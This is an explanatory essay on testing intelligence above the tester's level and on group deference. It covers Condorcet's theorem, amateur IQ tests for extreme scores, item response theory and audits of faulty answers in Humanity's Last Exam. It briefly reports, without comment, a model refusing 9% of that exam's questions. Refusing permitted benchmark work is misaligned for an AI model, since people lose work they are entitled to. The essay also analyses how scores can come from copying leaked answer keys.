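# Testing for intelligence above the tester's own level, and whether a group can be smarter than members who defer to it

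## The two puzzles

When teachers mark exams, employers interview applicants, or engineers run AI systems through benchmarks (standard sets of questions), the judge usually knows more than whoever takes the test. Two puzzles come up when that is not so. The first is whether people can build a test that shows something to be more intelligent than they are. The second is how a group can know more than its members if every member adopts the group's opinion. People have argued over the first mostly in essays and blog posts. Philosophers and political theorists have written about the second, starting from a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French thinker.

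### Testing someone abler than oneself

A school spelling test can illustrate most of the terms used here. The teacher is the examiner, the pupils are the examinees, each word is an item, and the teacher's list of correct spellings is the answer key. If the list misspells "accommodate" as "accomodate", a pupil who spells the word correctly loses a mark. If six pupils get all twenty words right, they have reached the test's ceiling, and their scores don't show whether one of them is a far better speller than the rest. A full score still gives a floor for a pupil's ability, because it shows that the pupil can spell words at least as hard as those on the test.

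The first argument then runs like this:

1. A test needs items and a way of telling right answers from wrong ones.
2. Humans supply both.
3. Judging an answer takes as much ability as producing it.
4. So a test reaches only as far as answers that humans could have produced themselves.
5. So no score on a test shows ability beyond the human level.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which is easy to leave unstated. Without it, step 4 doesn't follow, because an examiner who could never produce an answer may still recognise one. Counterexamples to the premise are not hard to find. Spectators who could never have beaten Garry Kasparov at chess could see that a computer had, and checking a finished sudoku takes less skill than solving it.

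The premise does hold for some tasks. In 2024 an economist who blogs as Joy published a passage by ChatGPT on why general relativity and quantum mechanics conflict, and added that if it had got something wrong, "I'm not qualified to notice". She had no answer key, and spotting a mistake in a page of physics prose takes roughly the knowledge needed to avoid making it. Because the premise fails for other tasks, the strength of the first argument depends on the task.

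In *The Level Above Mine* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, gave an early informal version of the testing puzzle. He offered it as a rule from experience that people can't distinguish between levels of intelligence too far above their own. Someone once told him, seriously, that he was really bright and "ought to go to college". The speaker had noticed that he was clever but not how clever, and recommended the highest level they could recognise. Yudkowsky suggested that levels more than about one standard deviation above the observer (15 points on the usual IQ scale) start to blur together, though he called this figure a "wild guess". In a follow-up post, *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008), he asked whether the best physicist of ancient Greece could have visualised Newton, and conceded that comparing minds by eye only works for an observer who has reached a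 sufficient level.

This is a weaker claim than the numbered argument. Even with blurring, a judge can tell that someone is above a certain level, as the person who recommended college did in correctly putting Yudkowsky above the average. Yudkowsky was also writing about impressions formed over lunch or from somebody's website, not about tests with questions and an answer key. A story in his essay hints at a way round the rule. He asked a friend, Marcello Herreshoff, whether he knew anyone of substantially greater native intelligence than Yudkowsky, and Herreshoff named the mathematician John Conway. When Yudkowsky asked how he had reached that judgement, Herreshoff started to explain a maths problem he had worked on with Conway. Yudkowsky doesn't say how able Herreshoff was, so the story can't refute the rule, but working on a problem together gave Herreshoff evidence that a general impression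 would not have.

A blunter and more recent version is *Measuring ASI* (2026), a blog post about benchmarks for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human. The blogger complains that human examiners can only test "for things that humans already know", and proposes having the AI write a test for people instead. The AI counts as superintelligent if human experts with all their usual tools can't answer the questions, if it has the answer key, and if people can easily verify the answers once they see them. The blogger later added that the AI must be able to solve its own test without the key, since otherwise it could win with a riddle about a secret. The blogger tried Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and both resorted to such riddles. Gemini, for example, challenged humanity to find a particular twenty-word sentence that it had already composed.

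The remedy conflicts with the complaint. People who can verify an answer that no expert could find are judging better than they can produce, which is impossible according to premise 3. The blogger confuses what humans already know with what they can check. Humans can check more than they know, and the size of that difference determines how far above their own level they can test.

### Groups whose members defer

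Four friends are splitting a restaurant bill. One adds it up in her head and gets £84. This is her own judgement, meaning what she concludes from her own evidence, setting aside what anyone else thinks. The other three then each announce £87. She decides she has probably made a mistake, so her considered belief, the one she holds after taking other people's opinions into account, is now £87, even though her own sum still comes to £84. When she pays her share of £87 on their word, she defers, meaning she uses their judgement in place of her own. Whether this is wise depends on whether the three answers are independent. If the friends did separate sums, a mistake by one gives no information about whether another made a mistake. If two of them read the total off the third one's phone, the three answers provide no more evidence than one.

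Writers use different terms to separate a person's own judgment from what the person believes after taking others' views into account. List and Pettit (2003) call the former "private judgments" in *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?* In *Wise Groups and Humble Persons*, Skipper distinguishes what a person judges independently of others' influence from what the person believes all things considered. Commenters on the online essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* contrast "credence by my lights" with "credence all things considered", where a credence is a degree of belief.

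It is not always clear what counts as deference, as Estlund, Waldron and colleagues (1989) admit in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest*. Two cases from Hazlett's *Preferring Non-Testimonial Belief is a Social Virtue* help clarify it. A newcomer who sees experienced colleagues file into a building at mealtime and concludes that it must be the mess hall has deferred to them, although nobody spoke. Someone who accepts a conclusion because a colleague's argument convinced him has not deferred, since his belief now rests on the argument and no longer on the colleague's word.

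With these terms, the second argument goes:

1. A group's opinion consists of its members' opinions, put together somehow.
2. A group deserves deference only if its opinion is better than a member's.
3. If every member defers, every member's opinion simply is the group's opinion.
4. Then the group's opinion is no better than any member's.
5. So a group that deserves deference loses its advantage once it gets it.

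In the extreme case, every member defers to the others, as when people choosing a restaurant all want to go "wherever the rest of you want."

List and Pettit give the fullest statement, and they start from Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose that an odd number n of people vote on a yes-or-no question, that each is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, and that their judgements are independent given the true answer. The chance that the majority is right is then

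P_n = Σ C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. Condorcet showed that P_n is greater than p for any such group of three or more, and that it approaches 1 as the group grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

A problem arises when the voters learn the theorem. Each can see that the majority is more likely to be right than she is, and working out her own answer takes time and effort. So she has a reason to free-ride by skipping the work and going along with the rest. If enough people do this, their votes stop being independent and the theorem no longer applies. List and Pettit call this a problem of reflexivity, drawing on Karl Popper's idea that people who understand a theory about themselves may change their behaviour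 until the theory no longer fits.

Goodin (2002), in *The Paradox of Persisting Opposition*, found a related oddity in elections. If voters treated one another's votes as evidence, as Bayesian rationality requires, even a fairly small majority should persuade everyone else, and opposition should disappear. Opposition persists, so voters evidently defer much less than this.

### What "no better than any member's" means

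Step 4 is ambiguous. If a member's "opinion" means their considered belief, the step is trivially true, because people who have all adopted the group's opinion are right exactly when the group is right. The step then implies nothing about how often the group is right.

If a member's opinion means the member's own judgement, the step becomes the substantive claim that a group of people who defer can do no better than its members could have done alone. List and Pettit describe a case in which this is false. Suppose the 101 people, who are each right 60% of the time, truthfully tell one another what they have privately concluded. Then they vote, and everyone wants to cast a correct vote. Those in the minority know that the majority is right about 98% of the time, so they switch, and the vote is unanimous. The votes are now far from independent, but the verdict is still right about 98% of the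 time, compared with 60% for any single member. Everyone has deferred to the group without making it less accurate, because all the private judgements were counted before anyone switched.

List and Pettit point out one drawback. A majority of 90 to 11 is normally much stronger evidence than one of 51 to 50, but once the minority has switched, the tally is 101 to 0 in both cases.

Deference harms a group when members defer before they have contributed anything. If a hundred members simply copy the first speaker, the group of 101 is right 60% of the time, like the speaker. Hazlett imagines hostages whose captor will free them if they answer a hard true-or-false sum correctly. They agree to work on it separately and compare answers. One of them, Elinor, finds maths dull, so she watches lectures instead and copies her neighbour's answer. She still votes, but the group loses the check that her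 own working would have provided on the other answers.

Estlund and colleagues make the same distinction, calling deference "the culprit, not communication". Voters who exchange information should become better judges if they still judge for themselves. But when they follow leaders as blocks, the effective number of voters falls to the number of blocks.

So the second argument, read as a claim about own judgements, goes through only when those judgements never reach the group.

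Hazlett also measures how far one voter depends on another, as the probability that A votes a certain way given that B does, minus the probability that A votes that way regardless. On a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, someone who always copies scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Two voters who don't influence each other but are each right 60% of the time still score 0.02, because both lean towards the truth and so agree with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. List and Pettit avoid this by holding the true answer fixed. Voters are then independent if, given that answer, learning how B voted does not change the probability that A is right. Competent people will agree a lot without any copying, so one should suspect copying when they keep making the same mistakes.

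### Where the puzzles meet

To defer sensibly, a person has to recognise a better judge than herself, which is the first puzzle again. Goodin, in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, holds that deference avoids being blind when people use their own independent judgement about when to defer, how far, and to whom. Someone who lets others answer a question therefore still has to assess those people. If Yudkowsky is right about blurring, she may be able to tell that two advisers both know more than she does, but not which of them knows more.

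The puzzles are also connected because the "humans" in the first argument could work as a group. A panel may be able to mark answers that none of its members could mark reliably alone. *Optimizing Individual and Collective Reliability* (Daoust 2022) gives an example with three jurors and five trials. William and Harry each reach the right verdict in three trials, and Melania, who reasons in unorthodox ways, does so in two. All three are wrong in one trial, but exactly two are right in each of the other four, so the majority verdict is right in 80% of trials, compared with 60% for the best individual jurors.

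Then Melania replaces her odd methods with more reliable ones. Her own score rises to 60%, but the jury's falls to 60%. Two of her three correct votes now make no difference, because they are in trials where William and Harry are either both right or both wrong.

Five invented trials prove little, and Daoust warns that such tables can mislead, so he also works out a general case. In it, 65% of problems are ordinary and 35% need a special approach. A regular juror is right on 99% of the ordinary problems and 50% of the special ones, or about 82% overall. A jury of five regular jurors does hardly better, at about 82.5%, because its majority is still right on only half of the special problems. Replacing two of them with erratic jurors, who are right on only 10% of the ordinary problems but 90% of the special ones, raises the jury's reliability to about 91%.

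A panel of this kind raises the ceiling of a test above any single examiner's level, but not above what the panel can judge collectively. Daoust compares this to the screening of research proposals, where experts rarely meet or talk and may vote separately on whether a proposal is promising. A funding officer who replaces the least reliable screener with someone more conventional may end up with a worse panel.

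## IQ tests for one person in a million

Psychologists ran into the testing puzzle when they tried to measure the cleverest people alive. An IQ test has an answer key like any other test, but the number of right answers (the raw score) means little by itself. Thirty right out of forty might be brilliant or mediocre, depending on the questions. So the publisher first gives the test to a norm group, a sample of people meant to represent the population, and turns each raw score into a rank within that group. If 30 right answers beat 84% of the norm group, they put a person one standard deviation above the average on a bell curve, and the publisher calls this an IQ of 115. In general,

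IQ = 100 + 15z,

where z is the number of standard deviations above the average. Some tests use 16 points per standard deviation instead of 15, including the three magazine tests described below.

Standard tests have a ceiling partly because they include too few hard items. Darryl Miyaguchi's website *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests* reproduces a 1985 magazine column by Scot Morris, who noted that the difference between an IQ of 145 and one of 150 may come down to one or two questions. Norm groups also contain too few people with very high scores, which is why the major clinical tests stop at about 160, as the test vendor RIOT IQ explains in *Who Is Chris Langan?* The Mega Society, a club for people who score at the one-in-a-million level, gives the limit of the Stanford–Binet, one of the oldest IQ tests, as 160, or one person in 30,000. A norm group of 3,000 random people would have about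 a one-in-ten chance of including anyone at that level.

A person who scores higher than all but one in a million people is about 4.75 standard deviations above the average. That is an IQ of 171 on a scale with a standard deviation of 15, or 176 on a scale with a standard deviation of 16. A publisher would have to test ten million randomly chosen people to expect ten at this level, and the sample could easily contain seven or thirteen by chance.

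### Three tests in a magazine

Nobody has run a norming study of that size, but amateurs found a cheaper way to reach people with very high IQs. *Omni*, an American magazine of popular science and science fiction, printed Kevin Langdon's Langdon Adult Intelligence Test in 1979. It later printed the Mega Test (1985) and the Titan Test (1990), both by Ronald Hoeflin, the founder of the Mega Society. Readers mailed in their answers along with their scores on tests they had taken before.

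*Do the Mega and Titan Tests Yield Accurate Results?* (Redvaldsen, 2020) is the main independent study of Hoeflin's tests. The Mega Test has 48 items, half verbal analogies and half spatial and numerical problems. It has no time limit, though Hoeflin suggested spending no more than a month, and he allowed reference books and pocket calculators. In a typical Titan item, there is an ant at each corner of a cube. All the ants start crawling at the same time, each along a randomly chosen edge to a neighbouring corner, and the test-taker must find the probability that no two meet. The next items repeat the problem for an octahedron, a dodecahedron and an icosahedron.

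A setter can often start from the answer and build a puzzle around it, so writing a hard item may take less ability than solving it. That counts against premise 3 of the first argument, that judging an answer takes as much ability as producing it. But setters make mistakes that more able examinees notice. Hoeflin tried out one item in which a box holds ten marbles of unknown colours. Someone draws a marble at random ten times, putting it back and mixing the box after each draw, and it is white every time. What is the chance that all ten marbles are white? One volunteer wrote back that he could defend several answers. If every number of white marbles from none to ten was equally likely beforehand, the answer is 67%. If somebody filled the box by tossing a coin for each marble, white for heads, it is 7%. An examiner who overlooks that the answer depends on such assumptions will mark some good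 answers wrong.

The tests drew very different numbers of people. Langdon recalled in *Noesis* (1996), the Mega Society's journal, that more than 20,000 answer sheets arrived in the first three months. Redvaldsen counted 3,258 *Omni* readers who took the Mega Test and 391 who took the Titan.

In a 1987 newsletter that the Mega Society keeps online, Hoeflin described his fourth attempt to convert raw scores on the Mega Test into IQs. Nine people in his sample reported an IQ of 132 or less on an older test, the California Test of Mental Maturity. Among everyone who reported a result on that test, the nine lowest Mega scores were 7 right answers or fewer, so he matched 7 right answers to an IQ of 132. He repeated this with five tests at many levels, averaged the results and drew a curve. He had too little data above 4.5 standard deviations (about one in 300,000), so he extrapolated the rest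 of the curve, including the whole one-in-a-million region.

Hoeflin's first attempt had put a perfect score at 184, the third at 190 and the fourth at 183. In *Reply to Rick Rosner on Comparative Statistics*, Langdon reports getting 178 from his own analysis of Hoeflin's data. With a standard deviation of 16 points, the same answer sheet would be about one in two million at 178 and one in a hundred million at 190. Hoeflin called the 190 suspect. The volunteer who questioned the marbles complained that the size of his own group had changed by a factor of more than 100 since the test came out.

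### What the critics found

The psychometric reviewer Roger Carlson complained in 1991 that Hoeflin was "overinterpreting the weak data of a self-selected sample", a criticism the Mega Society quotes on its own admissions page. Nobody supervised the test-takers or checked the scores they reported. This could matter, because readers of the online forum LessWrong reported IQs in a survey that were about 10 points above what their SAT scores (from the American college entrance exam) would predict, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs*. Many of the *Omni* readers also reported Stanford–Binet scores higher than an adult can get, so Redvaldsen concluded that these dated from childhood and threw out the Stanford–Binet data.

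The Mega Test also agrees poorly with the tests meant to give its scores meaning. Redvaldsen cites a correlation of 0.374 with the Stanford–Binet and 0.137 with the Wechsler test for adults, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Correlations with two other tests were higher, at about 0.56. The correlations are low partly because nearly everyone in the sample was clever, just as height predicts skill at basketball less well among professionals than in the whole population. Still, a correlation of 0.137 gives little reason to treat the Mega Test as an extension of the Wechsler scale to higher scores.

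Redvaldsen then converted the scores again, starting from an average of 15 right answers, which he put at an IQ of 137. He concluded that Hoeflin's latest figures were five points too high at 20 right answers and eleven too high at 40. He thought that the Titan Test reached only the one-in-100,000 level, but that the Mega Test probably reached one in a million.

That last conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because none of Redvaldsen's readers scored at the level he assigned to one person in a million. He had 1,566 readers with IQs of 137 or more, and he assumed that their abilities were distributed like those of all people in that range. About 1% of the population is that able, so on his assumption the readers are equivalent to the top 1% of about 150,000 random people. A group of that size would include, on average, 0.15 people at the one-in-a-million level. The best reader got 45 right,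 which Redvaldsen put at an IQ of about 170, and he placed the one-in-a-million level at 46, 47 or 48.

In a later comparison on the Mega Society website, Langdon wrote that claiming accuracy at or near the ceilings of these tests was "stretching things considerably", and proposed lowering the club's entry level to one in 300,000. The Mega Society stopped accepting new scores on all three tests after answers leaked, most recently for the Titan in 2020.

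### What a perfect score shows

Better data would have helped Hoeflin, but a test has a ceiling even when its norms are flawless. Item response theory, a standard statistical model of testing, makes this precise. It gives each person an ability θ, measured here in standard deviations above the human average, and each item a difficulty b on the same scale. The chance that the person solves the item is

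P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

When ability θ equals the item's difficulty b, the chance P of a correct answer is one half. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply P rises as θ passes b. The item's information about θ is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when P is one half and shrinks towards zero as success becomes nearly certain. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the items.

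Suppose a test has 30 items, each with a = 1.5 and b = 3. For a person at θ = 3, each item provides 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.5625 units of information, so the test provides 16.9 units and the standard error is 0.24, or less than four IQ points. A person at θ = 6 solves 98.9% of the items, so the test provides only 0.73 units and the standard error is 1.17, or more than 17 points.

| Ability θ | Chance of solving an item | Standard error | Chance of a perfect score |
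|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.24 | one in a billion |
| 4 | 82% | 0.32 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 95% | 0.57 | 23% |
| 6 | 98.9% | 1.17 | 72% |
| 7 | 99.8% | 2.45 | 93% |

A perfect score is good evidence that a person is above 4, since someone at 4 would manage it only about once in 400 attempts. But it sets no upper limit, because a perfect score becomes more likely as ability rises. The ability that best fits the score is therefore infinite. A test normed on humans can give a valid lower bound on a superhuman examinee's ability, but it can't show how far above that bound the examinee is.

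Adding items with b = 6 would raise the ceiling, and an examiner might well be able to write some. But to confirm that their difficulty is 6, she needs people of about that ability to try them. About one person in a billion is six standard deviations above the mean, or roughly eight people alive today. Miyaguchi's list of high-IQ clubs includes a Giga Society for them. Seven standard deviations is about one in 800 billion, far more people than have ever lived. Some people do rank at one in a million, but rarities beyond the best living person describe only the tail of a mathematical curve. If an AI outscored everyone, comparing it with the norm group would not show whether it was slightly or far ahead. The examiner would need a different unit, such as a rating based on results against other players, as in chess, or a difficulty in bits calculated from the item itself.

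### Using the whole world as the norm group

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to build a scale for AI with all of humanity as its norm group. They use 18 separate scales for abilities and kinds of knowledge. On each one, an item that a share p of the world's population would solve has level

L = −log_B(p),

where B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, one person in ten can solve a level 1 item and one in 100,000 can solve a level 5 item. "Humanity" here includes babies and people with dementia, so it is easier to beat 99% of humanity than 99% of educated adults.

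Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues took results from school exams, online reasoning tests and a British health study, and asked language models to convert them into estimates for the whole world population. In one example, 19% of the fifteen-year-olds in PISA, an international school survey, could work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The researchers described those pupils to the models and asked what percentage of everyone alive would succeed.

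To check the method, the researchers gave the language models a subgroup's results and had them predict the full sample's results, which were already known. On a set of online reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international maths and science test for schoolchildren, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true results was between 0.5 and 0.7. Assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup would have given an error of about 13 points and a correlation of 0.83, so the models added little or nothing on TIMSS. The predictions were worst for a group of countries that included Singapore, Finland and Egypt, where the correlation was close to zero.

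There is even less evidence for the top levels. PISA tested at most about 450,000 students, so an item that one person in a million can solve would probably have got no right answers. Romero and colleagues instead had a language model rate how demanding each item was, then fitted a straight line between those ratings and the estimated success rates, with far fewer hard items than easy ones. The fitted base, B, ranged from 1.26 for spatial reasoning to 32 for "volume", which is roughly how long a task takes a person. If level 5 means one person in B⁵, that is about one in three for spatial reasoning and one in more than 30 million for volume. The researchers treat this as a reason to revise the levels.

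They also deny that the project is circular, pointing out that people could adopt the average human foot as a unit and then measure other objects with it. That is a fair defence of using humans to fix the unit, but it doesn't address the top of the scale, where there are no human results and language models' estimates are used instead.

### Whether there is one scale to be high on

The argument so far assumes that intelligence is a single quantity, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to weight the countless goals and environments. Suppose Ann scores 90 on verbal problems and 50 on spatial ones, while Bob scores 60 and 85. With equal weights, Bob has the higher average, 72.5 to 70. If verbal problems count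 double, Ann does, 77 to 68. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that people don't show, so the choice of weights would matter a great deal.

Their objection also undermines giving IQ tests to machines. A human's IQ score is interesting because people who do well on such puzzles tend to do well at other things. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that this correlation is a fact about humans. A machine that scores 150 has solved as many puzzles as a very clever person, but nobody can infer its other abilities from that.

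The best reply is that abilities are correlated, so the weights matter less than the Ann and Bob example suggests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the human evidence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single weighted sum of the scores, which psychologists call *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation between people. When researchers compared *g* scores from separately constructed sets of tests, the correlation was above 0.95. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every choice of tests gives a different but equally good ranking, at least for humans.

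AI models show a similar pattern. Krakauer found that one factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports about half for a more varied set of benchmarks.

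These numbers are hard to interpret because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words, not because a single ability lies behind both. Krakauer raises this problem and also analyzes shorter periods separately. The main factor explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The second figure comes from only four models, too few to confirm a change.

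Epoch AI asks whether the common factor reflects one deep ability, or whether it arises because developers work on many unrelated abilities at once to meet customer demand. It also found a smaller second factor on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out, because they were good at long computer tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence that the common factor arises from developers working on many abilities at once.

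Even a strong common factor among humans and another among AI models would not settle how to compare a human with an AI. The two factors could weight abilities differently, and an AI's pattern of strengths might match no human's. An AI that did better than every human on every kind of task would be clearly above them whatever weights one chose, even without a single scale. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a mixture of strengths and weaknesses is much more likely, and then whether the AI is more intelligent than humans depends on which tasks one counts.

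## Humanity's Last Exam: a test whose answers experts already know

IQ scores mean little at the top because they depend on how many other people scored as high. An exam with an answer key needs no norm group, because the score is the share of questions an examinee gets right. The examiners can therefore ask questions that only a few specialists can answer. Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known attempt to test AI this way. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released it in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, and nearly 1,000 experts contributed. Examples include translating Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone, counting the paired tendons that one small bone supports in a hummingbird, and identifying closed syllables in Biblical Hebrew (University of Sydney, 2026).

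### How the organisers chose the questions

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) offered $500,000 in prizes for questions for *Humanity's Last Exam*, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best and $500 for each of the next 500. Every question needed a short, easily checked answer that somebody already knew or could work out, which ruled out open research problems.

Before any reviewer saw a question, the organisers' system put it to several leading AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The system rejected a short-answer question if any model got it right, but allowed one model to be right on a multiple-choice question, since that could be luck. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. Experts then reviewed these in two rounds, but they did not have to check an author's full reasoning if it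 would take more than five minutes. For the hardest questions, a reviewer could therefore defer to the author, leaving an answer in the key that rested on the author's judgement alone.

The filter also makes the first scores hard to interpret. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, o1 had the best score at launch, 8.3%. But the organisers had used o1, among other models, to throw out easy questions. Similarly, a pupil tested only on the words he misspelt last week will score badly, however well he usually spells. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores were partly by design.

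A model that the organisers used to filter the questions can still score above zero, because it doesn't always give the same answer twice. If it solves a question half the time, it has a 50% chance of failing it during filtering and then a 50% chance of solving it in the exam. So a few points above zero may be noise. DeepSeek's R1 came out after the organisers had collected the questions and still scored below 10%, which is some evidence that the questions were hard for more than just the models used to filter them.

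Scores rose quickly. OpenAI's deep research, an agent that searches the web, reached 26% within weeks of the exam's launch (Fortune, 2025). The organisers had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, which was only slightly early. The record in mid-February 2026 was 48.4%, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, according to Live Science. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 53% in June, even though it refused to answer 9% of the questions. By late October, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' independent ranking, *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, with 61.4%. These figures come from different testers under different conditions, so small differences between them mean little.

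### Wrong answers in the key

Rejecting questions that models can answer also raises the share of questions with wrong answers. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them come with a wrong answer. If the models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those survive. Nearly all of the 50 bad ones survive too, because a model that answers one correctly doesn't match the key and is marked wrong. The share of questions with wrong answers has then risen from one in twenty to about one in five (about 50 of 240), and reviewers have five minutes per question to find them.

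FutureHouse, a research lab that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, published an audit of the exam in July 2025. As Ríos (2025) describes in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*, an agent called Crow and some outside specialists checked the answers to all 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions against published research. The literature directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos, too, blames the selection rule. A contradiction in the literature doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, since published papers also contain mistakes, but 30% is far too many contradictions to explain that way.

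The organisers responded with their own check. Phan and colleagues report that experts disputed 15.4% of the answers across the exam, and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if one expert's opinion is enough to count an answer as disputed, which is much closer to what FutureHouse found. They also started HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam they can keep correcting.

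*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, was the largest audit. Outside specialists judged the question, answer and explanation of all 2,500 items, and several AI models made eight attempts at each question. The company's own experts then decided on each item. Only 668 items passed unchanged. The auditors repaired another 1,143 after two independent teams proposed corrections, and left 689 undecided.

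Many of the 1,832 items that failed the first check did so only because of a faulty explanation, which doesn't affect marking. Among the items that failed, the auditors found wrong answers in 36.8% of those in maths and 38.2% in biology and medicine. In chemistry and computer science, about two-thirds of the answers were correct. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the auditors could confirm fewer than 30%, mostly because they couldn't decide either way. These percentages cover only items that failed the first check, so the error rates for whole subjects must be lower.

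The models' scores allow a rough estimate of the share of items the auditors changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the items where the auditors had changed the question or the answer, and 9.95 points on the full text-only exam. If its score on the unchanged items stayed the same, the changed items make up 9.95/38.0, or about 26%, of the exam. The same calculation gives almost the same figure for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

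One of the repairs shows how hard it can be to determine the right answer. The question was about speculative decoding, in which a small, fast AI model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. Test-takers had to say how often the draft would be accepted if both models were the same. The original answer was slightly less than always, because the hardware rounds numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly always, which is what the formula gives, though an engineer could reasonably defend the original answer as a description of real machines.

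The 689 undecided items, more than a quarter of the total, are good evidence for premise 3 of the first argument, that judging an answer takes as much ability as producing it. Zhai and colleagues had the questions, the official answers and usually the authors' explanations, and still couldn't tell whether these items were sound. A panel with more kinds of specialist might have settled some of them, since the auditors attempted repairs in only five fields.

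### How a faulty key treats a perfect examinee

If 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, an examinee that is always right scores 90%, while one that knows everything the authors know and makes all their mistakes scores 100%.

Programmers create the second kind of examinee on purpose. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes software for running AI agents on many benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam. To check that the marking works, the developers run an "oracle" that can't answer any questions itself but submits the stored answers, and it scores 100% on the exam.

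More generally, let e be the share of items with a wrong answer in the key. Let a be the examinee's chance of being right on the other items, and m its chance of giving the same wrong answer as the key on the faulty ones. Its expected score is

S = (1 − e)a + em.

If e is still 10%, an examinee with a = 95% and m = 60% scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 91.5%, which is more than the examinee that is never wrong scores.

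Nobody can score above 1 − e without agreeing with some of the mistakes in the answer key. An examinee who scores 96% on this exam must have matched at least 60% of the wrong answers in the key, because the sound items are worth only 90 points. An AI might match them because it saw the published questions in training, learnt the same false claim from the same textbook, or guessed what the question's author had in mind. Near the top, the score therefore increasingly measures how much an examinee resembles the people who wrote the test.

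A faulty answer key matters less at lower scores. Zhai and colleagues compared seven models under the old and new versions of the exam. All seven gained between 7 and 12 points, and their ranking stayed the same. On the changed items alone, however, GPT-5.2 rose from third, almost 6 points behind Claude Opus 4.6, to first, 2 points ahead of it. The new version may slightly overstate AI ability, because models helped to propose the repairs and because a question becomes easier once someone supplies a missing condition.

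If every answer that the organisers' experts disputed is wrong, an examinee who made no mistakes would score about 85% on the original exam. The best score of late 2026 is more than 20 points below that, so a better model could still score higher. But a rise from 85% to 95% on the original exam would be a reason to suspect the model of copying.

### What a near-perfect score would show

If someone corrected every mistake in the exam and an AI then got nearly all 2,500 questions right, it would have matched the experts in each of their own fields, at least on short questions with definite answers. Live Science says experts score around 90% in their own fields, but Phan and colleagues report no measured human score, so it is unclear how well experts would do. Question writers also have the advantage of choosing their own questions, which even close colleagues might not be able to answer. Phan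 and colleagues say a high score alone would not show that an AI can do research on its own, where much of the work is deciding what to ask.

The AI would also have shown greater breadth than any single human, which doesn't require a near-perfect score. About 41% of the questions are in maths. A mathematician who could answer all of them, in every branch of the subject, and 5% of the other questions would score 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.05, or about 44%. No such mathematician exists, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 17 points higher than that.

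The exam can test for more breadth than any one examiner has, because each question needs only one author who knows the answer, whereas a jury needs most of its members to be right about the same case. The hummingbird specialist and the Hebrew scholar can each add an item that the other couldn't mark. The first argument concluded that no score shows ability beyond the human level. That conclusion is false if "the human level" means what any one person can do, but the exam is no counterexample if it means what humans can do between them.

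A high score on the exam might reflect only breadth of knowledge, which an encyclopaedia also has without being called intelligent. The organisers tried to exclude questions that a quick internet search would answer. Scale AI describes the exam as a test of both "depth of reasoning" and "breadth of knowledge", but a single total doesn't show how much of each an examinee has. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the full exam as a legacy test and uses a selection of 1,000 questions, half for reasoning and half for knowledge. If an AI scored high on both halves, it would be hard to argue that it had only an encyclopaedia's breadth of knowledge.

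Humanity's Last Exam also tests breadth only in academic subjects. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The top five got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed repeatedly on four related versions of each task. So an AI may know more subjects than any professor and still be less reliable than a child at simple tasks like these.

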